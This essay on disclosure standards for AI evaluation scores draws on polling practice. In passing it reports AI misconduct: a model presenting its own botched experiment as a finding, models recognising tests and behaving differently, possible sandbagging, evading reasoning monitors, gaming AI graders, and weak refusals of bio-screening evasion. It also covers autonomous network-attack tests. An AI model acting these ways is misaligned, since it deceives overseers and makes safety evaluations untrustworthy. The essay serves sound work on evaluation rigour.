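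Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index would not have shown this gap to someone choosing between them for office work.

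*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks and real work differ. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Real work also requires people to notice their own mistakes. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

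Epoch's study differs from an election, however, because Epoch chose the tasks and graded the work by hand, whereas votes need no grading. It also used few tasks. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on the average gap would then be about ±17 points, as large as the gap itself. (With so few tasks, the multiplier is 2.23, not 1.96.) The study is a good warning about index scores, but it may not measure the difference between these two models precisely.

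AI evaluations have no equivalent of an election to check results against, so readers can't rely on a developer's accuracy record and depend more on knowing the method. They also find it harder to learn which details matter. American pollsters, for instance, learned the importance of weighting by education from their errors in the 2016 election.

But most polls are never checked against an election result either, and AAPOR requires the same details for them as for election polls. Breaking down an index can also show some differences that the overall score hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

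Tests based on paid work come closer to a real outcome. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Some of the rise may come from stronger scaffolds, which the Center introduced along with the newer models. Epoch AI had argued in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* that the first round probably didn't elicit the models' best performance. Readers therefore need the same details about elicitation for a test on real work as for any other benchmark.

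### Items seldom come from a defined population

A pollster can draw people from a sampling frame that covers nearly the whole population, but nobody has a list of all the tasks in law or software engineering from which to draw a random sample.

Some benchmark makers use a substitute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that tests such as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields by share of the economy or from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They think this is a mistake because AI's impact is uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Fourteen specialist partners helped them create its 206 tasks, to make them representative of each field.

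Specialists don't choose tasks at random, though they may be good at recognising representative ones, so the margin-of-error formula is no more justified here than it is for quota samples. The confidence interval that ISED recommends describes how a model would do on similar questions. Readers have to decide what counts as similar, and a claim about similar questions is much narrower than a claim about law or science.

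Test makers also choose tasks based on earlier results. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping easy tasks makes sense in a study of what AI can't yet do, but it lowers the average score. A model that averages 65% on 11 tasks would average 68% if the test had kept a twelfth task on which the model scored 100%.

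Readers therefore learn less from a margin of error on an AI score than from one on a random-sample poll, and more from an account of how the evaluator chose the items. AAPOR's rule for volunteer samples would work well for AI evaluations. An evaluator could either state the assumption that makes the margin meaningful or say that the score has no margin of error beyond the items tested.

If developers publish results by type of task, readers can manage without a defined population because they can apply their own weights. Suppose model A solves 90% of coding tasks and 40% of legal ones, while model B solves 65% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, each model scores 65%. A company whose work is four-fifths coding and one-fifth legal could expect 80% from A, but only 50% if those proportions were reversed. It could expect 65% from B in either case.

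This works only if there are enough items of each type. GDPx averages about 19 tasks per field, and a score of 50% on 19 right-or-wrong tasks has a margin of error of about ±22 points.

### Published items end up in training data

Reading last month's polling question about the president is unlikely to change someone's opinion, but a model that has trained on a published test question can repeat the answer without having the ability the question was meant to measure. This problem, called contamination, needn't involve exact copies, since developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, as ISED points out.

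AAPOR's rule on exact wording therefore can't extend to every item in an AI test. But contamination doesn't justify withholding the number of items, their format, their source or the date they were written. Dates matter because some answers change. ISED gives the example of asking who is prime minister of Canada, which a model could answer correctly for one year and wrongly for another.

Test makers can add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. This protects the test only if developers look for the string. A stronger precaution is to keep some items secret and compare scores on the secret and published items. If a test maker splits 400 items at random, publishes 300 and keeps 100 secret, the two sets should be about equally hard. If a model then scores 85% on the published items and 70% on the secret ones,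 the 15-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about ±10 points, so it is probably due to contamination rather than chance.

Epoch checked whether prior knowledge explained models' performance in a video game by having them play Slay the Spire, which came out nearly ten years ago, and then its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95% of games there, compared with 85% in the original. Even allowing for that, the model did reasonably well in the less familiar game, so prior knowledge alone probably doesn't explain its results.

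Outsiders can't find mistakes in test questions or answer keys that are kept secret. Vendrow and colleagues could find the errors in older tests only because they could read the questions. Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks, judged three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four because it lacked information.

A test maker can reduce this drawback by letting an independent body inspect the secret items and by publishing them once the test is retired. ISED describes impartial outside organisations as well suited to keeping and administering secret items. They would still need an agreement with each developer, since anyone who tests a model on the developer's servers also sends the developer the questions.

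### Some details would help an attacker

Full disclosure can embarrass a poll's sponsor, but for some AI evaluations it could also give readers dangerous information. A set of questions and answers about biological weapons might teach readers how to make one, and a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could show others how to do the same. Instead of publishing the contents of such a test, ISED recommends describing how the evaluator built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

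The danger justifies withholding some of a test's contents, but not most of what a reader needs. An attacker learns next to nothing useful from the number of items, the human experts' score or the level of agreement between graders. Even an example question can remain informative after heavy redaction. McCaslin and colleagues show this with a made-up question about modifying a pathogen, in which they black out the name and the method and replace the steps in the answer with notes on their number and length. They add that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. A reader can still see that the test demands long practical instructions and not just facts.

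Testers can also wait to publish a weakness until the developer has fixed it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when the separate filters for biological content were switched off. Versions with the full safeguards refused these requests throughout. SecureBio told OpenAI about the weakness on 30 October, and OpenAI later supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, so readers learned about a serious weakness without learning how to exploit one.

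A developer can still call a detail dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. An attestation from someone who has seen the withheld material makes this harder.

### Developers train the model they test

Developers train models to give particular answers, often for good reasons. OpenAI's change after SecureBio's warning, for example, presumably made the model safer. Pollsters don't train the members of a standing panel this way, though answering many polls may change them slightly.

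It also made the second test result harder to interpret. The value of a perfect score on a repeated test depends on what the developer did between the two attempts. If a model refuses all 50 dangerous requests in a test, and the requests are new to it, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 6% of similar requests. If the developer trained the model on those 50 requests, the evaluator can't draw that conclusion, because the model may have learned to refuse them and little else.

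Developers can tune a model to a grader as well as to a set of questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If so, the model would do better on tests graded by AI than on tests graded by humans. Epoch's hand-graded results fit this explanation, but also several others.

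Readers of AI scores need to know whether the developer trained the model on the test, on close copies of it, or with the same grader. A developer could follow AAPOR's whole list without disclosing this, because the list covers how a pollster measures opinion, not how people formed it. Disclosure can also make the problem worse, because a developer who knows exactly how others will test and grade a model can more easily tune the model to that test. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage such tuning.

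The remedy is for someone other than the developer to write new test items after training has ended. If a new version of a model gains 15 points on the old test and 3 on the new one, most of the improvement was specific to the old test. Developers can still train models for useful tasks. A high programming score that results from extensive training in programming is legitimate, provided the model can also solve problems it hasn't seen.

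### Models can recognise a test

People always know when they are answering a poll, and some adjust their answers to make a better impression. As long as a firm keeps the same methods, the resulting error probably stays about the same from one poll to the next. Models recognise only some tests as tests, and the share they recognise can change with each new version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models had similar results on most alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

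Similar results can hide a large change. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

$$\text{measured misbehaviour} = (1-r) \times \text{misbehaviour in real use}$$

where *r* is the share of tests it recognises. If an older model recognises half its tests and misbehaves in 5% of them, its real rate is 10%. If a newer one recognises three-quarters and also misbehaves in 5%, its real rate is 20%. Running more tests would narrow the margin around 5% without bringing it any closer to 20%.

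These figures are invented, and models don't necessarily behave better when they recognise a test. A model might misbehave more if it thinks the situation isn't real. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raised this possibility after GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. SecureBio tested the model separately and found both gains and losses, so ordinary variation could also explain the drop.

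Developers can publish how often a model mentions that it is being tested, and report results separately for runs with and without such mentions. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The runs without mentions therefore don't reliably show how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Disclosing this problem warns readers about it but doesn't give them a corrected score.

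Evaluators may be able to get closer to one by comparing tests with ordinary use. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel-emissions tests as a warning to AI companies. The cars' software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions until they were over. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. (Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, whereas a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach, which uses the company's own traffic from its coding agent, Codex, to simulate deployment and forecast misbehaviour.

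### The developer is tester, sponsor and subject

A campaign has a stake in the results of the polls it pays for, but it usually hires a separate firm to conduct them, and neither controls what the respondents think. An AI developer can build the model, choose the tests, run them and decide which scores to publish. AAPOR's rule on naming the sponsor adds little here because the developer's name is already on the report.

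Readers need to know which scores the developer could have reported. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Both scores are genuine, and the higher one may be a better guide to what the model can do with the right support. But a reader who saw only that score could easily compare it with another model's score from the standard software.

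EconoTimes also noted that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI created. OpenAI may have an innocent reason, such as plans to replace the test. But a company that creates a test, runs its own model on it and decides whether to report the score should explain a missing result, because nobody else may be able to.

In-house testing has one important advantage. A company needs accurate results for its own decisions, so its private records are probably more reliable than its publicity. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case of the drug company Merck, which had worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx and obscured it. This supports requiring AI developers to publish all their relevant results more than it supports ignoring the tests they run themselves.

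Developers also let outsiders test some models before release. OpenAI's September system card has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Its access included a version without any biological safeguards, which ordinary customers never get. Outside testers are freer than the developer to publish an unwelcome result, but they depend on the developer for access and time. Readers should know what access the testers had and who paid them.

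### What evaluators can do that pollsters can't

An evaluator can start a fresh session and give the model the same item again with only one setting changed, but a pollster cannot go back to July 2026 and question the same 1,165 people again as if for the first time.

House effects are easier to measure in AI evaluations than in polls, because an evaluator can give the model both versions of every item. To test two versions of a question on 1,000 people, a pollster normally gives each version to half of them. If about half of each group agrees, the difference between the versions has a margin of error of ±6.2 points. For a model given both versions of 1,000 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results, the margin is ±3.1 points, and repeated runs would usually narrow it further. A developer that suspects its prompt or scaffold raises the score can check by rerunning the test with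 a different one, so it has little excuse for not reporting the effect.

Outsiders can rerun an AI evaluation only if they have the same model and equipment. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough, because some tests use private model versions, scaffolds or items. Developers also withdraw old models, so an independent body might need to rerun a test soon after the original.

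Evaluators can also record far more than pollsters. Software can save every prompt, answer, action and grade, along with the settings and the time. A reader of such a log could spot that a token limit had cut off 22% of the runs, which can't be seen in the headline score. A dishonest developer could easily use AI to invent a convincing log, but an inspector with access to the model could rerun a sample of the items and compare the results. Nobody could repeat Research 2000's telephone calls in the same way. Like a pollster's raw data, though, a log doesn't show why the developer chose one set-up over another unless it includes the runs the developer decided not to use.

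Pollsters must protect respondents' identities when they share individual answers. An evaluator who uses invented test items that contain no real person's information can publish each answer without exposing anyone, as long as the contents are safe to release and the test will still be useful after publication.

Privacy still matters when a test includes medical records, real conversations or the results of people who took it for comparison with the model. It matters particularly for tests built from ordinary use, which are the most likely to contain somebody's private work, though they may also be the hardest for a model to recognise as tests.

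## Which details should accompany an AI evaluation score?

A full log of an AI evaluation contains far more than anyone will read. A detail belongs beside the headline score if it helps readers avoid a mistake and is worth the effort of producing it. Breakdowns are the obvious details to include first, because very different results can have the same average.

### Two models that both score 62%

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 200 tasks, of which 150 are easy and 50 are hard. Each solves 124 of them.

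| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 150: 80% (73–86%) | 4 of 50: 8% (3–19%) | 124 of 200: 62% (55–68%) |
| B | 99 of 150: 66% (58–73%) | 25 of 50: 50% (37–63%) | 124 of 200: 62% (55–68%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated with a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

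where *p* is the share of tasks solved, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96. The simpler margin-of-error formula works badly for small groups and for results near 0% or 100%, where it can even produce negative percentages.

On the hard tasks, the models are 42 points apart, with a margin of about ±16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A buyer should choose A if less than a quarter of the work is hard, and B if more than a quarter is. If the hard tasks were difficult steps in a cyberattack, B would be much more dangerous than A, even though their total scores are the same.

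Results reported by difficulty depend on labels such as "easy" and "hard", which may not suit AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives such results for FrontierCyber, a test of finding unknown security flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, perhaps because different tasks are difficult for models than for people, or perhaps because the groups are too small to compare. To tell which, a reader needs the number of challenges in each group and an account of how the testers assigned the labels.

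### Twenty failures, eighteen of them in one language

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests in several languages during a safety test and complies with 20. Its failure rate is 2%, with an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. But 18 of the 20 failures are among the 60 requests in one language. The failure rate is 30% (20–43%) in that language and 2 in 940, or 0.2% (0.1–0.8%), across all the others.

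Hardly any user would face the 2% rate, because it averages two very different rates, weighted by how many requests the test's designers happened to write in each language. If the weak language accounted for 20% of harmful requests in real use, the model would comply with about 6% of them. If it accounted for 1%, the model would comply with about 0.5%.

Averages over different kinds of harm can mislead in the same way. A model might refuse nearly every request about weapons but comply with many about fraud. Ghosh and colleagues note that safety test suites already report results by risk category, so the data for such a breakdown often exists.

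Naming the weak language would also tell attackers which one to use. The developer can publish the size of the gap immediately and name the language after fixing the problem.

### The danger in small groups

If failures were spread evenly, a group of 60 requests would contain about one, so chance can't plausibly account for 18. Most differences between small groups are much less clear.

If the model's true failure rate is 2% in every language, and the test has 16 languages with 60 requests each, there is about a 41% chance that at least one language will show four or more failures, a rate of 6.7% or higher. A reader who looks for the worst language will therefore often find one that seems over three times as dangerous as the average, even though the true failure rate is the same in every language.

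The same thing happens if somebody divides model B's 50 hard tasks into five subjects of ten tasks each. Even if B has a 50% chance of solving every task, there is a 44% chance that it will solve at least eight or at most two of the ten in at least one subject. A journalist could easily mistake a high score in chemistry, for example, for evidence that the model is especially good at it.

Relative comparisons can be even more misleading. If A had solved 4 of the 50 hard tasks and B had solved 7, B's developer could truthfully advertise that B solved 75% more, even though the difference would be 6 percentage points with a margin of error of ±12.

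A small group with no failures can also give false reassurance. If the model refuses all 20 requests in some language, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in that language is below about 14%.

These calculations assume that each request provides separate evidence, but the 60 requests might be six requests, each reworded ten times. If the model nearly always responds the same way to all ten versions, 18 failures amount to roughly two failures in six, and the interval stretches from about 10% to 70%. Grading errors could also explain the result. An AI grader that misclassified 30% of harmless answers in that language as harmful would produce about 18 apparent failures even if the model had never complied.

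Evaluators can reduce these dangers by choosing the groups before the test, publishing counts and intervals, and using new items to retest any group with a suspicious result. With 500 new requests in the weak language, a failure rate of 30% would have a margin of ±4 points. Evaluators should also avoid dividing the results too finely. Splitting 1,000 requests by ten languages and eight kinds of harm leaves about a dozen in each combination, so publishing one breakdown by language and another by harm is better.

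### Test conditions in the UK's cyber report

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report in which the test conditions mattered as much as the score. AISI reported that it had tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and take control of it without human help. AISI had deliberately left no weak route into the network.

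Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI stated several conditions that affect the meaning of these results. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) repeats this warning near the top. AISI also tested a non-final version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards.

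AISI also disclosed that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. In effect, they began like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The next version of Zero Energy will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately. Automated security controls were in place, but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would escape detection on a defended network.

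AISI reported that one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs is missing because an unrelated fault in the computing equipment cut it short. Readers can see that counting this run as a failure would lower the result only from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs against the Zero Energy network. If the runs were independent, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But the 12 runs amount to one item attempted 12 times, so more of them would give a more precise estimate of the success rate on Zero Energy without showing how the model would do on other networks.

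GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because AISI said it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If it also had 12 attempts, an evaluator could rule out only success rates above about 22%, and only for the budget and prompts AISI used.

### Every run, and the model that made it

An earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, shows why evaluators should publish both a single-attempt score and a multiple-attempt score. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator could say that both Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra "solved" an AISI network, even though Mythos Preview failed in most of its attempts and Astra succeeded in all of its own.

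A reader who has the result of each run can also estimate how a more persistent attacker might do. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten Mythos runs, and 35 of them contain no success, so an attacker allowed three attempts would have succeeded at least once about 71% of the time.

AISI also plotted how many steps each model completed against the number of tokens it used, so readers could see how performance changed with the budget. It shaded the range between the best and worst runs, but that range depends on the number of runs. Several of the older models had 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens and only 5 with up to 100 million. If results are normally distributed, the range over 5 runs will on average be about a third narrower than the range over 15, even when the model is no more consistent. AISI marked where the number of runs dropped, which guards against mistaking a narrower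 range for greater consistency, but publishing the individual results would remove that problem.

A model's name may not identify what an evaluator tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated industrial system that no previous model had completed, so it was probably better. Readers need the exact version and dates to know which result belongs to which model.

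McCaslin and colleagues also propose that developers who tested only an earlier version of a model estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the released version. The estimate can be a short description, since there is no established method for calculating the difference.

### Graders and exclusions

Two graders can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree badly about failures. Suppose they both check the 1,000 answers in the safety test. Each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of those are the same answers. The graders agree on 98% of all the answers, because they agree that most are harmless. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

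$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If two graders each marked a random 2% of answers, they would agree about 96% of the time. The 98% agreement here therefore gives a kappa of only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that reported only the 98% agreement would make the grading look far more reliable than it was.

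A developer that uses an AI grader should also give the grader's name and version. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from models in their own family and scored them more favourably.

Evaluators also have good reasons to exclude some items, such as questions with a faulty answer key. But exclusions can raise a score without any improvement in the model. If model A's developer drops ten of the tasks that A failed, A's score rises from 62% to 65%. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' made-up examples, the evaluator excludes 7% of responses because the graders can't settle their disagreements. If a report gives the number of exclusions, the reasons for them, and the score with every excluded item counted as a failure, readers can see the most that the exclusions could have raised the score.

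### The proposed list

Based on these cases, ten details should accompany an AI evaluation score. The last is needed because a developer who can choose among several versions or tests will tend to publish the luckiest result.

| Detail | Error it exposes | Polling counterpart | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Results by task type or difficulty, with item counts | Treating models with different strengths as equal | Subgroup results, though AAPOR requires only the unweighted numbers behind published ones | Labelling the items |
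| 2. Safety results by language and kind of harm, with item counts | Overlooking a serious weakness in a small group | The same | Translation, and graders who know each language |
| 3. The result of each run, and the spread | Mistaking a lucky run for typical performance | None within a single poll | Computing time for repeated runs |
| 4. Single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores | Confusing occasional success with reliability | None | Almost none once the runs exist |
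| 5. Results with and without safeguards | Mistaking a refusal for an inability | Separate details for each sample or mode | A second series of runs |
| 6. Elicitation and budget | Mistaking a weak test for a weak model | Question wording, mode and efforts to gain cooperation | Possible loss of trade secrets |
| 7. Grader agreement | Trusting a score that another grader would change | Agreement between human coders | Experts' time |
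| 8. Excluded items and runs | Missing failures that somebody removed | Excluded interviews and other quality checks | Almost none |
| 9. Exact model version and test dates | Applying a score to a different model | Dates of data collection | Almost none |
| 10. Every version tested, and every evaluation run but not reported | Taking a selected result for a typical one | None in AAPOR's code; Britain's inquiry proposed a register | Embarrassment, and clues for competitors |

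Developers would need a limit on the tenth detail, because they may test a model hundreds of times during training. They could list every evaluation of the released model and of any version they seriously considered releasing, and give a short reason for each missing result. An entry might read "five biology tests run, three reported, one stopped because the answer key was wrong, one withheld at the test maker's request", which would let readers ask about the two missing results.

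A list written at publication may still omit decisions that the developer would rather not disclose. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether they decided before or after a test which scores would indicate danger. Ghosh and colleagues leave most such decisions to preregistration, in which an evaluator records the plan before starting. The tenth detail would be much easier to check if developers registered their tests this way.

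### Three tiers

AAPOR's code separates what a pollster must publish at release from what it must supply within 30 days of a request. A similar division would keep AI model reports readable, but AI evaluations also need a third tier for details that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to give to anyone who asks. Many of the ten details span more than one tier.

| Details | Published at release | Supplied on request | Shown only to an independent party |
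|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Breakdowns | Main groups, with counts and intervals | Finer breakdowns, and how the evaluator assigned items to groups | Groups whose names would help an attacker |
| 3–4. Runs and attempts | Number of runs, average, spread, and both kinds of score | Each run's result on each item, identified by number | Full transcripts of sensitive runs |
| 5. Safeguards | Both results, or a statement that one test didn't take place | Refusal rates for each kind of request | Methods for getting around the safeguards |
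| 6. Elicitation and budget | Scaffold, tools, number of attempts, time and token limits, and cost | Exact prompts and settings | Private scaffold code and dangerous prompts |
| 7. Grading | Who or what graded, and the level of agreement | Grading instructions, and agreement by group | Dangerous answers and their grades |
| 8. Exclusions | Number, reasons, and the score if all count as failures | A list of excluded items and runs | The text of secret items |
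| 9. Version and dates | Version, test dates, and any difference from the released model | Known differences in ability | Technical details of unreleased versions |
| 10. Unreported tests | Number of versions, names of tests, and reasons for missing results | Results that are safe to release | The complete record of tests and versions |

The independent party should publish an attestation about the third tier, confirming that the published totals match the full records, that the developer's list of tests is complete, and that the withheld details are sensitive.

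AAPOR's 30-day limit is too long for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a reader who waited a month for details of the older model would have received them halfway through its time as the company's leading model. Testing software has already created the files that make up most of the second tier, so a week should be enough. A developer could avoid handling requests by posting the files at release.

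When a pollster can't supply the records needed to calculate a response rate, AAPOR requires it to explain why and to mention the gap as a limitation. The same rule should apply to AI developers that had no second grader or have lost their records.

### What would it cost?

Most of the list would add little work for safety teams, which developers will say are already short of time, because an evaluator who has calculated a headline score already has the result for each test item. Reed and colleagues found that developers could fill some gaps by copying a few facts, such as the number of questions, from a benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria.

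Repeated runs, tests with and without safeguards, and human grading cost money. At a median of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy used about $2,000 of computing. A second series with safeguards on might cost about the same, or much less if the model refused at the start. That is small compared with the five months AISI spent building the network. Expert grading can be a heavier burden. In McCaslin and colleagues' made-up examples, graders spend about eight minutes on each question, and experts check 192 of an AI grader's 1,920 grades. At that speed, the check would take one expert about 26 hours.

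A university group testing a harmless ability shouldn't have to pay for repeated runs and a check of the grader. It could instead disclose that it ran the test once and didn't check the grader. Developers who cite a score as evidence that a powerful model is safe to release should pay for both, since a mistake could do far more harm.

Testing software should produce most of the first two tiers automatically, much as Evaluation Cards assemble records from existing databases. People would still need to explain exclusions and missing results.

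### Would it give away trade secrets?

Some of these details could help a competitor. A scaffold may have taken months to build, and a list of unreleased versions might reveal what a company is working on. But a company can state that a model had 20 hours and 50 million tokens without publishing the scaffold's code. AISI published the median time and cost of an attack, and neither figure reveals how OpenAI built its models.

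The independent party can inspect the code and the unreleased versions. Rivals could still learn something about a company's pace from the number of versions, but that number would be less useful to them if it were published only when the model came out. By then, readers have a strong claim to the number, because the developer is asking them to believe a score that may be the best of many.

### Would readers misuse the numbers?

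Small groups will mislead some readers no matter how carefully a developer labels them, and so will other details. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's headline used the five hours, although the article also gave the median of 15.4 hours. Thesis9 adds that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI took to build the network, even though building a test and passing it are different tasks.

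Publishing more figures makes it easier for people to pick out a dramatic one. But because AISI also published the median, a careful reader could correct the impression. If it had published only "solved in every completed run", readers would have known nothing about the time or cost. Similarly, if a developer withheld the breakdown by language to avoid confusing people, readers would believe in a 2% failure rate that applied to almost none of them. Developers should publish counts and intervals, and should not rank groups when the samples are too small to distinguish them.

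### Would developers fill it with boilerplate?

AAPOR's rule on limitations shows how easily disclosure can become a standard paragraph that applies to every poll. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than asking whether a report describes how the developer made the test.

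The ten details are mostly numbers, names and dates, which are harder to copy from one model report to the next. A developer can still write "technical reasons" beside every exclusion, but this would do less damage if the report also showed, next to it, the score with all exclusions counted as failures, because readers could see how much the exclusions changed the result. Boilerplate is hardest to prevent in the explanations for unreported tests. A developer could call every missing result "preliminary", and only somebody with access to the records could check whether that was true.

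## Who could make AI developers disclose and check what they say?

Someone with access to a developer's records could check its reasons for leaving out a result, but the developer usually decides who gets access. Pollsters faced pressure from several sources, most of it mild. The table lists each source with its nearest equivalent in AI.

| Possible enforcer | Sanction in polling | Nearest equivalent in AI |
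|---|---|---|
| Professional body | Public censure | None |
| Membership badge | Loss of the badge | The EU's list of companies that have signed its code of practice |
| Independent raters | A low rating | The Foundation Model Transparency Index and grades under STREAM |
| Journals and newsrooms | Refusal to publish | Conference checklists, which reviewers rarely check |
| Governments | Fines and published corrections | Laws in California and the EU, with New York and Illinois following in 2027 |
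| Auditors | Little beyond the experts who check polls for France's regulator | Voluntary reviews now, and compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 |

AAPOR could censure people because pollsters recognised a common profession. The people who test AI models work for developers, government institutes, universities and non-profits, and they have no shared code. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade group that four developers founded in 2023, publishes guidance on testing. But commercial pollsters resisted a standards board in 1947, which suggests that such a group is unlikely to be strict with its own members.

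Raters can embarrass a company, but the company may then decline to cooperate, as most did with the Transparency Index in 2025. A newsroom could apply the Associated Press's polling rule to AI and refuse to report a score without its test conditions. Developers would lose little, since they announce models on their own websites to customers already waiting for them.

The owners of tests and leaderboards have more leverage. Arena already makes some developers confirm in writing that the model on its site is the one they will release. An owner that keeps its test items secret can refuse to run the test for a developer that won't publish the conditions, and it knows how many times it has run the test for each developer.

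### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These companies have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, including its thresholds and its use of outside evaluators. It could write this framework before running any tests. But for each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in its model report.

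The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by the model, or a loss of control. This definition doesn't cover a programming score or a finding that a model often helps with ordinary fraud when asked.

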